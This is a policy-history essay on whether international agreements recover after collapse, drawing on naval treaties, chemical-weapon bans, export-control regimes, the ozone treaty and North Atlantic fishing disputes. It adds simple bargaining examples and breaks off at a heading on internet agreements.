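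In 1937 a telegram from the U.S. State Department listed Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union among the countries that had agreed to the 14-inch gun limit, and described a British plan to ask Japan whether it wanted to be the only country opposed. Japan stayed out, and the limit went up. In February 1938 Japan refused to reveal its building plans, arguing that sharing them would achieve little without limits on quantity. Three months earlier it had secretly begun building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons. On 30 June the three signatories raised their battleship limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons, though Britain had wanted a lower figure, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, 1938). The members could therefore respond to Japan without leaving the treaty, but only by loosening it. Britain denounced the naval treaties when war broke out in September 1939.

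No treaty has capped the surface fleets of the leading naval powers since then. A likely reason is that the war destroyed the Japanese navy and left the American one far larger than any other, so the United States, the one country whose consent was essential, had little to gain from a cap.

Costlow also blames the treaties in part for the war itself, arguing that Britain and the United States built too slowly because they expected further agreements, which gave Japan a chance to strike while it was ahead. Tight budgets and public opinion would have slowed them anyway, so it is hard to say how much the treaties added. Costlow also cites a September 1941 prediction by the Japanese government that the American navy would overtake its own after the following autumn. Japan had left the treaties and found within seven years that it was going to lose the race. Gorbachev drew a similar conclusion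 about the arms race in the 1980s and made a deal, but Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, so a state that discovers it was better off with limits will not necessarily return to them.

### Poison gas

At the Hague peace conference of 1899, states agreed not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating gas. The agreement bound them only in wars among themselves, and it lapsed if an outsider joined either side, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's text of *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*.

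Germany, France and Britain were all parties to the declaration when German troops released chlorine near Ypres on 22 April 1915. The gas came from cylinders in the trenches rather than from projectiles, and Nonproliferation eLearning's *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons* treats the attack as a way around the ban. Both sides were soon firing gas shells as well, so it hardly matters here whether the attack broke the letter of the declaration. Gas attacks continued daily until the end of the war, according to The Trench, a research site on chemical weapons.

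A general ban on poison gas took ten years to return, and one attempt failed on the way. The Versailles treaty of 1919 prohibited gas only for Germany. In 1922 the powers at Washington signed a treaty that banned its use by all of them, but it never took effect because France objected to its limits on submarines and would not ratify it. France accepted the gas ban, and later became the first country to ratify the Geneva Protocol, which restored the general ban. Keohane expects grouping issues together to help states trade concessions, but here it blocked a gas ban that everyone accepted.

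The Geneva Protocol of 17 June 1925 covered only gas and germ weapons. It banned their use in war, whatever the means of delivery, which closed the gap that the cylinders had exposed. Germany, France, Britain and the Soviet Union had all joined by 1930. The United States signed but did not ratify until 1975, and Japan did not ratify until 1970. States could still make and store gas, and many reserved the right to use it if an enemy did so first.

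On the question of whether limits return, this counts as a fairly complete success. The 1899 declaration covered only use and had no inspectors, so the Protocol restored everything states had lost in 1915 and added a little more. No such treaty was possible during the war, which took up more than three of the ten years.

It is less clear how much the new rule restrained anyone. The main armies in Europe kept large stocks of gas throughout the Second World War and did not use them in battle. But Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, Japan used it in China, and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s, and none of the victims had a comparable arsenal. This pattern suggests that fear of retaliation explains much of the restraint, as it does in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The Protocol may still have helped by making clear which act would bring retaliation.

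UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, estimates on its *Chemical Weapons* page that 25 states were developing chemical weapons in the 1970s and 1980s. Inspections came only with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which states signed in January 1993 after 12 years of negotiations. The convention bans making and keeping chemical weapons as well as using them, and an inspectorate in The Hague has checked compliance since it took effect in April 1997.

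The convention also avoids the old problem of wording by banning toxic chemicals for any purpose it does not expressly permit, so nobody has to list every weapon in advance. Specialists call this the general purpose criterion. The Trench traces the idea to a draft treaty at the failed disarmament conference of 1932–1934. The idea took about 60 years to reach a treaty on chemical weapons, although the Biological Weapons Convention had adopted it in 1972.

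Ten years after Ypres, states restored a ban on using gas, but without verification. The treaty with inspectors came 78 years after Ypres and was an addition to that ban, so the gas case does not show that cooperation comes back stronger after a collapse.

### Air war

The same 1899 conference banned dropping explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature" for five years (ICRC, *Declaration (IV,1)*). The ban expired on 4 September 1905, and a second Hague conference renewed it on 18 October 1907. That gap was about one-fifth as long as the gap in the ban on gas.

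The 1907 renewal of the ban on dropping explosives from balloons was nearly worthless, because Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify it. France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia stayed out, and Austria-Hungary signed without ratifying. A note by the legal scholars Schindler and Toman, reproduced in lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907*, explains that advances in aviation since the 1899 conference had made states, and the great powers in particular, more cautious about giving up bombing from the air. Some of the powers that could barely do it in 1899 expected to be good at it by 1907.

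The declaration against dropping explosives from balloons applied only in wars among its parties, and lapsed once a non-party joined in. Germany was not a party, so the declaration did not cover its airship raids on Britain in the First World War. Italy, also a non-party, had dropped bombs from an aeroplane in Libya in 1911. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons* records that Ethiopia joined on 2 August 1935, two months before Italy invaded it and bombed it from the air.

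The ban still exists legally because it was to last until the end of a third peace conference, which never met. Fiji confirmed its membership in 1973. The 1907 delegates also made a more useful rule in the Hague regulations on land warfare. They added the words "by whatever means" to a ban on attacking undefended towns, so that it would cover attacks from the air. That rule protects certain targets but does not restrict the technology.

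### Technology exports

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep weapons and sensitive technology from the Soviet bloc. Members agreed on lists of controlled goods, and a government that wanted to sell a listed item to the bloc needed every other member's consent. Enforcement was uneven. In the early 1980s a subsidiary of the Japanese firm Toshiba sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers.

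CoCom's embargo lost its target when the Soviet Union broke up, and the members closed CoCom on 31 March 1994. They kept most of their controls as national policy while they negotiated a replacement, so this break was milder than the others. Thirty-three states, including Russia, founded the replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, in July 1996.

The new body kept CoCom's method of common lists, but it is not aimed at a named adversary, and members cannot veto one another's sales. Each government decides for itself what to export and reports some of its decisions to the rest. If one member refuses a sale, another can still make it, but should tell the others. The commitments are political and not legally binding, as SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes.

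Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement still decide by consensus, so any of the 42 can block a change to the control lists or the admission of a new state. This mattered little until Russia, a member, invaded Ukraine, another member, in 2022. Russia has since vetoed several additions to the lists, according to SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*. It has also held up new members, including Montenegro, according to a Montenegrin government document cited in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025). The other members cannot easily expel Russia because it would have to vote for its own removal, according to a report covered by the trade journal WorldECR (2024).

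The Wassenaar Arrangement still updates its export controls. *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists updated controls on lasers, imaging sensors and seabed surveying equipment, and the removal of some items that no longer have military significance. These revisions are mostly technical, and governments now control the disputed items outside the arrangement. SIPRI finds that a growing number of states, and the European Union, have used their own laws to adopt the controls that Russia blocked. The United States also imposed its controls on AI chips outside Wassenaar.

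These governments are rebuilding part of CoCom, with many of the same members and again with Russia as a target. They have not restored members' power to veto one another's sales, so the new controls depend on each government continuing to refuse sales its own companies want to make.

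## Did the ozone treaty ever break down?

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has never broken down. It has bound the main producing states since it took effect in 1989, and none of them has left. Members have broken its rules, sometimes for years, but each of the large breaches discussed below ended while the treaty stayed in force, so the treaty was repaired rather than rebuilt.

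We therefore cannot learn from the ozone treaty whether cooperation returns after a collapse. Counting it as a rebuilt regime would repeat the mistake of studying only the survivors, which Eilstrup-Sangiovanni describes. We can instead use it to study why breaches that might have ended another agreement did not end this one.

| Strain | How it ended | Time taken | Why it was not a collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
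| Deadlock over limits, March 1985 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 30 months | No limits existed yet |
| Russia and neighbours miss the 1996 deadline | Russia stops production, December 2000 | 5 years | Russia accepted the limits and asked for time |
| Unreported CFC-11 emissions, from about 2013 | Emissions back to earlier levels in 2019 | About 6 years | China kept the ban and acted against illegal producers |

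### The deadlock of 1985

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable gases that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators and insulating foam. High in the atmosphere, sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet radiation. Governments began negotiating in 1981 and adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985. It covers research, monitoring and data exchange. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) notes that the convention does not require any cuts.

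The governments negotiating the convention wanted limits but could not agree on what to limit. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries proposed banning CFCs in most spray cans, which they had largely done at home. The European Community proposed a cap on production capacity, and its producers had plenty of unused capacity. Each plan would have cost the other side more than the side proposing it. The two camps signed the convention without limits and agreed to keep talking.

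Two months later British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by roughly 40 per cent. This "ozone hole" alarmed the public, but it probably contributed less to the treaty than people tend to assume, because nobody had yet shown that CFCs caused it. The aircraft measurements that settled the question came out just after the signing. The Montreal Protocol, which 24 countries and the European Community signed on 16 September 1987, required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. It limited both production and consumption, so each camp got part of what it wanted.

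The stakes also made agreement easier than in arms control. A US government analysis at the time estimated that these cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $1.3 trillion in benefits even if it acted alone. A country in that position gains from restraint whatever the others do, so it does not face a prisoner's dilemma.

### Substitutes and producers

DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them, since they would cost more than CFCs. The American CFC industry's lobby group backed international limits the same year. Its members expected regulation at home and preferred rules that also bound their European competitors.

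The treaty came before the substitutes. In 1987 no producer could yet replace CFCs in refrigerators on a large scale, but producers were confident they could develop substitutes, and the treaty meant they would have customers. The substitutes mattered more afterwards, because they made tighter limits cheap to meet and gave the companies that had invested in them a reason to defend strict rules.

### The parts of the treaty that allow repair

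The first is a restriction on trade with non-members. From 1990 members had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later they had to stop exporting to them as well. This worsens a state's outside option (what it would get without the agreement), and the effect grows with membership. Suppose staying out saves a country 10 in conversion costs but means losing its trade with members, and trade with the whole world is worth 40 to it. Staying out is better while members make up less than a quarter of the world market, and joining is better once they make up more. The same loss of trade discourages members from leaving. Two nuclear rivals cannot use this kind of restriction on each other because neither buys warheads from the other.

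Trade limits alone would have been hard on poorer countries, and China and India stayed out at first. In 1990 the members set up the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund is a side payment, a benefit that members give a state so that it joins or stays, and it also gives recipients something to lose if they cheat.

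A ten-member committee examines possible breaches and recommends a response to the annual meeting of all parties. It usually asks for an explanation and a dated plan for returning to compliance. Penalties are rare. In November 2025 the parties found that Libya was back in compliance and asked several other countries for plans or explanations. They also banned trade with North Korea in hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), weaker ozone-depleting gases that replaced some CFCs, because it had repeatedly exceeded its limits. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) records that the ban lasts until North Korea complies or the parties decide otherwise. It was the first suspension of its kind. North Korea remains a party to the ozone treaty, although it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

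Finally, the parties can tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list through an "adjustment", which binds every party without a new ratification. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In 1990 and 1992 the parties used adjustments to turn the 50 per cent cut in the original CFCs into a complete phase-out, first by 2000 and then by 1996. Nuclear treaties have no comparable mechanism, and a lower warhead cap has usually required a new treaty and another vote in the US Senate.

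### Missed deadlines in the former Soviet Union

The faster schedule caused the first serious breach. In May 1995 Russia, Belarus, Ukraine and two other formerly communist states warned that they might not stop using CFCs by January 1996. Their economies had shrunk badly, and because the treaty classed them as industrial countries, they could not draw on the Multilateral Fund.

The committee treated the warning as a report of non-compliance, which a state may file against itself. In December 1995 the parties made international aid for Russia conditional on better data and a phase-out plan, and allowed it to export CFCs only to a few of its neighbours. Russia objected to the export restriction but stayed in the treaty. Meanwhile, smugglers carried Russian CFCs to Western markets. In 1998 a group of donor countries pledged $19 million through the World Bank to close the Russian plants, and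 production stopped at the end of 2000. The Global Environment Facility, a separate international fund, paid much of the cost of converting factories that used CFCs.

Russia missed the deadline by almost five years, and bringing it back into compliance depended on other states being willing to pay. It helped that Russia wanted more time and money, not the CFCs themselves. In the dispute over intermediate-range missiles, by contrast, Russia denied the breach and kept the weapon.

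### The CFC-11 emissions

CFC-11 was used mainly to make insulating foam. The treaty has banned nearly all new production worldwide since 2010, and countries had reported almost none since 2006. Old foam still leaks the gas, so scientists expected emissions to decline slowly.

NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, measures CFC-11 at remote sites worldwide. Sunlight destroys roughly 2 per cent of the CFC-11 in the atmosphere each year, so its concentration would fall at about that rate if nobody emitted any, and it falls more slowly the more people emit. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the concentration fell at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012 and then only about half as fast. Using a simple model of the atmosphere, they estimated extra emissions of about 13,000 tonnes a year, plus or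 minus 5,000.

Changes in how air circulates through the stratosphere could also have caused the slowdown, so it did not prove that anyone was making CFC-11. More detailed simulations suggested that emissions might have risen by as little as half the initial estimate. But two other observations pointed to new emissions. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by half, which implied a northern source, and at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 levels began to rise and fall with those of other industrial pollutants.

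Remote monitoring sites can detect a rise in global emissions but are poor at showing where it comes from. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) used stations much closer to the likely source, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. CFC-11 spiked when polluted air passed over these stations, and the spikes grew after 2012. The team combined the readings with weather data to simulate where each plume had come from, and estimated that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with most of the increase coming from Shandong, Hebei and nearby provinces.

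That was 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. Stations in Europe, North America and Australia detected no increase in emissions nearby. The rest of the rise may have come from places too far from any station to trace, including other parts of China.

Journalists and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already reported that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* adds that Chinese authorities had found and closed some illegal plants. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park and colleagues, 2021) then used the same two stations to show that emissions from eastern China had fallen from a peak of roughly 15,000 tonnes a year to about 5,000 in 2019,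 below the 7,200 tonnes a year of 2008–2012. NOAA's global measurements also showed world emissions falling by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019.

The cheating went unnoticed for about five years, but ended within roughly a year of publication. China had good reasons to act. The producers were breaking Chinese law, the state had no strategic interest in cheap foam, and the Multilateral Fund had paid China to close its CFC plants. EFCTC, a European industry group, argued in 2018 that the extra emissions would not significantly affect ozone recovery because they added only about 1 per cent to stratospheric chlorine. That may be right for a short episode, but the new foam will keep leaking CFCs for decades.

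The stations were outside China and needed no permission from Beijing, so they revealed nothing except emissions, an advantage that arms inspectors lack. This comes close to the ideal in Coe and Vaynman's model, in which monitoring shows whether a state is complying and little else.

### The Kigali Amendment in 2026

Industry replaced many CFCs and HCFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In October 2016, the parties agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to add HFCs to the treaty. Under the schedule in the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), richer countries must cut production and consumption by 85 per cent by 2036 and poorer ones by 80 to 85 per cent in the 2040s. World HFC output peaked in 2023 and fell the next year. The amendment extended a working regime to new chemicals, so it is not a case of rebuilding either.

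By 18 November 2026, 176 of the Montreal Protocol's 198 parties had ratified its Kigali Amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). They include the United States, China and India, but not Algeria, Libya or Sudan. From 2033, members must stop trading HFCs with countries that have not ratified.

American support has depended partly on the companies that make the substitutes. Roll Call's *Trump drags feet on climate treaty and Republicans aren't happy* (2019) reported that 13 Republican senators urged President Trump in 2018 to submit the amendment for approval, warning that staying out would hand business to China. Congress passed a law to phase down HFCs in 2020, and the Senate approved the amendment by 69 votes to 27 in 2022, nearly the same margin as for New START.

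Trump's second administration is leaving the UN climate convention but still takes part in the ozone meetings. In May 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency gave supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses five or six more years before they must stop buying new HFC equipment. American manufacturers objected that they had already paid to convert their factories and would now lose sales to Chinese rivals with older products (Chemnick 2026, *EPA's HFC delay tests Trump's made in America agenda*). The delay shows that producers with money at stake can lose an argument about timing, but it affects only which equipment buyers may install. It does not change the national cap on HFCs, which is in the 2020 law and is how the United States meets its treaty commitment.

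Money is a more immediate worry. The United States has provided about a quarter of the Multilateral Fund since 1991, and American delegates complained in 2025 and 2026 that the last budget was too large. Experts advising the parties estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029. The Ozone Secretariat reported that the parties settled in November on $695 million, including $335 million left unspent from earlier years. Donors are right that past budgets exceeded what countries spent, but the new sum covers at most 57 per cent of the estimated need, just as HFC limits are due to apply to more countries.

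The parties also face a new discrepancy that resembles the CFC-11 case. It involves HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product of making an HCFC. Measured emissions are 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes a year higher than reported data can account for, and the treaty's experts have not found the cause. At the November meeting the parties encouraged countries to share emissions data voluntarily and asked for more analysis, but they could not agree on the terms for hosting new monitoring stations.

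## How have fishing agreements recovered after disputes?

Unlike the ozone treaty, fishing agreements often collapse. Of the four resources in the table, three have lost their catch rules twice.

| Resource | Catch rules stopped binding | Successor | Gap in months | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur seals | October 1941 | February 1957 | 184 | Rebuilt |
| Fur seals | October 1984 | None | – | Not rebuilt |
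| Pacific salmon | December 1992 | June 1999 | 78 | Rebuilt |
| Herring | December 2002 | January 2007 | 49 | Rebuilt |
| Herring | December 2012 | None for any year up to 2026 | – | Not rebuilt |
| Mackerel | December 2009 | March 2014, without Iceland | 51 | Partly rebuilt |
| Mackerel | December 2020 | June 2024, without the EU; Iceland joined in December 2025 | 42 | Partly rebuilt |

### How a moving stock can end a deal

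Patient states can sustain cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but only if each does better with the agreement than without it. When fish move to different waters, that can change which states are better off with the agreement.

In an example with invented numbers, three states share a fish stock that is worth 100 to them in total if they limit their catches together. Acting alone, they would get 25, 30 and 35, which add up to 90. An agreement can therefore leave every state better off, for instance with shares of 28, 33 and 39.

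Now suppose the fish spend more of the year in the first state's waters, and its outside option rises to 40. The three outside options now add up to 105, so no division of 100 can satisfy everyone, and payments that only redistribute the 100 do not help. The states need at least 5 more. The joint gain could grow, or a side payment could bring in something the 100 did not include, such as money from a national treasury. Access to a neighbour's waters also works if the visitor gains more from it than the neighbour loses. The other two states could instead penalise the first for leaving, which lowers its outside option.

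After a smaller shift, a deal is still possible, but not on the old shares. If the first state's option rises only to 34, the options add up to 99, which leaves room for a deal. But the old shares gave that state only 28, so the other two would have to accept about 66 between them instead of 72. They may refuse for years, as in Fearon's bargaining model, even though they would gain by agreeing.

### Fur seals

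Northern fur seals breed on a few islands, mainly the American Pribilof Islands in the Bering Sea, and spend much of the year in the open ocean. Hunters on land can take surplus young males and leave the herd able to grow, but hunters at sea also kill females and lose many of the seals they shoot. By 1911 sealing had cut the American herd from about two million to a few hundred thousand at most.

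The United States and Russia owned the seals' main breeding islands, while Canadian and Japanese ships hunted the seals at sea. In July 1911 the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain (acting for Canada) banned sealing at sea. In return, the United States and Russia each gave Canada and Japan 15 per cent of the skins taken on their islands. Hunting on land was so much more efficient that the owners still gained after giving up these skins. By 1940 the herd was back to around two million.

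Japan gave notice in October 1940, complaining that the larger seal herd was eating fish its own boats needed, and the treaty ended a year later. Within seven weeks Japan and the United States were at war. The four countries signed a new convention in February 1957, which again banned sealing at sea and kept the 15 per cent shares. It also set up joint research on how much fish the seals ate, the subject of Japan's complaint in 1940. The gap of more than 15 years is weak evidence of how hard the terms were to agree, because for much of it the parties were at war or had no peace treaty, and formal talks opened only in late 1955.

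The members renewed the convention several times, but after animal welfare groups campaigned against the hunt, the US Senate did not approve the 1984 extension. The convention lapsed that October, and nothing has replaced it. The loss mattered less than the table suggests. Demand for the fur had shrunk, so Canada and Japan lost little when they stopped receiving a share of the skins, and sealing at sea was no longer profitable. American law continued to protect the herd on the Pribilofs.

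### Pacific salmon

Salmon hatch in rivers, grow up at sea and return to the same rivers to spawn. On the way back many pass through another country's waters, so Alaskan boats catch salmon from Canadian rivers, and Canadian boats catch salmon bound for Washington and Oregon. The Pacific Salmon Treaty of January 1985 required the United States and Canada to prevent overfishing and entitled each to benefits equal to what its own rivers produce. Its detailed catch rules expired at the end of 1992. The treaty stayed in force, and the two countries agreed on limits for some fisheries but not on a full set.

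A warmer North Pacific was part of the cause. From the late 1970s it favoured Alaskan salmon and hurt the runs farther south. Alaskan boats caught more fish, including more Canadian ones, while Canadian boats had fewer American salmon to catch. Canada wanted compensation. On the American side, Alaska, the southern states and the Native American tribes with fishing rights could each block a deal, and Alaska had little reason to accept lower catches.

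Canada first tried pressure, charging American fishing boats C$1,500 each in 1994 to pass through its coastal waters. In July 1997, after Alaskan boats had taken unusually large numbers of Canadian sockeye, Canadian fishermen surrounded the Alaskan ferry *Malaspina* at Prince Rupert, British Columbia, and held it for three days. Alaska sued and suspended the ferry service. Canada and the United States did not reach a deal for almost two years after that.

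By then the two countries had fewer salmon to divide. Canada closed much of its coho fishery in 1998 to protect failing runs, and in March 1999 the United States listed chinook salmon in Washington's Puget Sound as threatened. The June 1999 agreement replaced most fixed catch ceilings with limits that rise and fall with the number of fish. It also created two funds for research and habitat in both countries, and the United States paid $140 million into them.

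The money helped because it came from the federal government. Alaskan fishermen did not have to pay for it out of their catch, so it added to the total available, like the extra 5 in the example. The two governments also stopped trying to calculate how many fish each owed the other. They have since renewed the catch rules twice, and the current ones run through 2028.

### Norwegian spring-spawning herring

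Overfishing destroyed most of this herring stock in the late 1960s, and the survivors stayed close to Norway. As the stock recovered, the herring resumed their summer migration across the Norwegian Sea towards the Faroe Islands and Iceland, and more countries began to fish them. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), the scientific body that advises governments on catches, reports in *Herring (Clupea harengus) in subareas 1, 2, and 5* (2025) that the total catch rose from 232,457 tonnes in 1993 to 905,501 in 1995, 77 per cent above the advised level. Iceland's catch rose from zero to 174,109 tonnes in the same two years.

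In Oslo in December 1996, the EU, the Faroes, Iceland, Norway and Russia agreed on a total herring catch of 1.5 million tonnes for 1997 and gave Norway a share of about 57 per cent, according to the *Agreed Record Of Conclusions Of Fisheries Consultations* (1996). Norway later demanded a larger share, arguing that most of the stock lived in its waters. The last agreement to use the original shares covered 2002. Agence Europe's *International agreement on 2007 catches of north east Atlantic herring* describes four years in which countries set quotas alone or in pairs. By 2006 these quotas were 32 per cent above the scientific advice.

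The European Commission (2007) announced a new agreement among all five parties in January 2007. The 2008 quotas in the Norwegian government's copy of the deal work out to 61 per cent for Norway, 14.5 for Iceland, 12.8 for Russia, 6.5 for the EU and 5.2 for the Faroes. The parties said they intended to keep these shares stable in future years.

The shares lasted six years. In 2013 the Faroes claimed a much larger part of the stock, and their catch almost tripled, from 36,190 tonnes to 105,038. The EU banned imports of Faroese herring and mackerel that August and lifted the ban a year later, after the Faroes had cut their quota. Their catch fell to 38,529 tonnes in 2014. The sanctions reduced Faroese fishing for a while but did not bring back an agreement on shares. By 2022 the Faroes were taking 15 per cent of the total catch, about the same proportion as in 2013.

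Since then the governments have continued to agree on the science. In 2018 they adopted a formula for setting the total catch, and in October 2025 they accepted a limit of 533,914 tonnes for 2026. But each still sets its own quota, and according to the record of the October meeting, published by the European Commission, doing so does not imply that any of them accepts the others' quotas. Without agreed shares, the total is a weak limit, because each country can claim that the others should make the cuts.

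The herring have also kept moving. ICES's *Norwegian spring-spawning herring in Northeast Atlantic and Arctic Ocean* (2025) reports that they have abandoned their traditional spawning grounds off central Norway and now spawn almost entirely from the Lofoten islands northwards. ICES thinks an unusually large generation born in 2016 led the fewer older fish north instead of following them south. Scientists are not sure what drives changes in migration more generally, which makes it hard to write a treaty that anticipates them.

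### North-east Atlantic mackerel

The EU, Norway and the Faroes used to share most of the mackerel catch. Then the fish spread north and west in summer. Iceland, which had no share, increased its catch from 363 tonnes in 2005 to 112,286 in 2008, according to ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025). From 2010 there was no internationally agreed quota. The Faroes raised their catch from 14,062 tonnes in 2009 to 122,050 in 2011.

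In March 2014 the EU, Norway and the Faroes reached a new deal, which gave the Faroes a much larger share than before. Iceland stayed out and caught 172,960 tonnes that year. Staying out was attractive partly because the other three were limiting their catches. The example above assumes that nobody cooperates once one state leaves, so it understates how well a state can do outside a deal when its neighbours keep limiting theirs.

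Brexit ended this deal. Britain, whose waters hold much of the mackerel, became a separate party, and Norway lost its right to fish there. According to *Regulering av fisket etter makrell i 2026* (2025), a paper by Norway's fisheries directorate, there has been no full agreement since the end of 2020. Norway's catch rose from 211,672 tonnes in 2020 to 294,086 in 2022, and by 2023 the quotas countries set for themselves were 52 per cent above the advised catch.

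Britain rebuilt cooperation on mackerel one neighbour at a time. A 2023 deal let Norwegian boats catch 60 per cent of their national mackerel quota in British waters, according to the Norwegian government's *Noregs fiskeriavtalar for 2026 og fisket etter avtalane i 2024 og 2025*. The Faroes joined in June 2024, according to IceNews' *Agreement reached for Northeast Atlantic mackerel quotas between Norway, Faroe Islands, UK* (2024). Iceland joined on 15 December 2025 under a four-party deal that runs to the end of 2028 and then continues unless a member gives a year's notice. The shares below come from the UK government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025).

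| Share of the total catch, per cent | Before transfers | After transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 28.24 | 26.40 |
| Britain | 25.36 | 30.55 |
| Faroe Islands | 13.35 | 12.00 |
| Iceland | 12.50 | 10.50 |

The other three members transfer 5.19 percentage points to Britain, or about 15,500 tonnes in 2026, probably at least partly in exchange for access to British waters. The arrangement between Britain and Norway, published by the Scottish Government, makes access conditional on neither country changing its share. Norway would therefore risk its access if it demanded more mackerel.

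The deal leaves 20.55 per cent for the EU, Greenland and Russia. The EU industry considers this too little to cover its own claim, World Fishing reports. The European Commission complained that nobody had consulted it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU angry over Atlantic mackerel fishing quotas set without it*. Russia set itself a quota of 67,548 tonnes, which is 22.6 per cent of the four parties' total and more than the deal leaves for all three. Talks among all the coastal states in March 2026 made no progress, according to the European Commission's *Commission regrets lack of progress in coastal states consultations on mackerel* (2026).

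The regional fisheries commission then turned to penalties. Since 28 August 2026, it has capped Russia's mackerel catch in international waters at 1,495 tonnes and barred other members' ships from refuelling boats that carry more, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026). These penalties could matter a lot, because Russia used to catch around 90 per cent of its mackerel in those waters.

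The four parties set the total catch limit for 2026 at 299,010 tonnes, although ICES had advised 174,357. The higher figure is what the usual ICES formula gives before ICES applies its stricter rule for badly depleted stocks. By ICES's estimate, choosing it raised the chance from 50 to 57 per cent that the stock would still be below its critical limit in 2027.

Mackerel catches in 2026 will total around 400,000 tonnes, about half the 2025 figure, according to *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026) from Norway's marine research institute, Havforskningsinstituttet. The institute puts the spawning stock at 3.2 million tonnes, just above the critical limit, and attributes this to the lower catch and a fair number of young fish. The advised catch for 2027 doubled to 352,938 tonnes, but even if countries follow the advice, the stock has a one-in-three chance of falling below the limit in 2028.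 British fishermen and processors welcomed the higher advice but still want a wider agreement (Strong, *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase*, 2026).

### Did falling stocks bring states back?

Falling stocks preceded some of these deals, but not most. The salmon agreement of 1999 and the mackerel deals of 2024 and 2025 came during declines, but the other three renewals came when the animals were plentiful or increasing. The seal herd was large in 1957, the advised herring catch rose by 75 per cent between 2006 and 2007, and the advised mackerel catch nearly doubled between 2013 and 2014.

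Growth in the joint gain probably helped, because a state could accept a smaller share without landing fewer fish. In 2007 Norway's share of the herring rose, but Iceland and the Faroes also caught slightly more than the year before. In 2014 the Faroes got a larger formal share of the mackerel, while Norway and Britain each landed about 70 per cent more than in 2013.

The herring breakdowns fit the same idea. The advised catch fell by 17 per cent for 2003 and by 26 per cent for 2013, each the first year without an agreement. When the total catch shrinks, a state that wants to keep its tonnage has to demand a larger share. But two breakdowns are not enough to establish a rule, and the mackerel deal failed in 2010 without any clear fall in the advised catch.

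Scarcity alone has not brought the herring states back to an agreement on shares, even though the spawning stock fell from 4.4 million tonnes in 2013 to 2.7 million in 2025. The example suggests why. If a decline halves both the joint gain and every outside option, the joint gain falls from 100 to 50 and the combined outside options fall from 105 to 52.5, so the states still cannot all do better by cooperating. Scarcity helps only if it reduces the gains from fishing alone by a larger proportion than the gains from cooperating. The mackerel negotiators may have reached that point in 2025, when ICES cut its advised catch by 70 per cent. Herring has never come that close to its critical limit during the dispute, so delay has done the states less harm.

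Delays in reaching a new agreement can still lead to overfishing. From 2007 to 2012, when countries had agreed on their shares, the total herring catch was within 1 per cent of the agreed limits. From 2013 to 2024, without agreed shares, boats caught 7.5 million tonnes, about 31 per cent more than scientists had advised.

The herring and mackerel deals broke twice because each renewal set shares to suit the conditions at the time. The parties to the 2007 herring deal promised stability but had no rule for changing the shares if the fish moved. The parties to the 2014 mackerel deal assumed that Britain would negotiate as part of the EU. The salmon agreement has lasted longer, partly because its limits adjust to the number of fish and partly because salmon are easier to divide. Each salmon, unlike a mackerel, comes from a known river in one of two countries, so no third state can make a new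 claim.

The four mackerel parties want ICES scientists to update their report each year on where the fish are, and they describe such evidence as a basis for setting shares. If they also agreed on a formula linking shares to the fish's location, a change in migration would no longer require a new negotiation. Without a formula, each update could give one of them a reason to ask for a larger share.

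## How were internet and data agreements renegotiated after failure?

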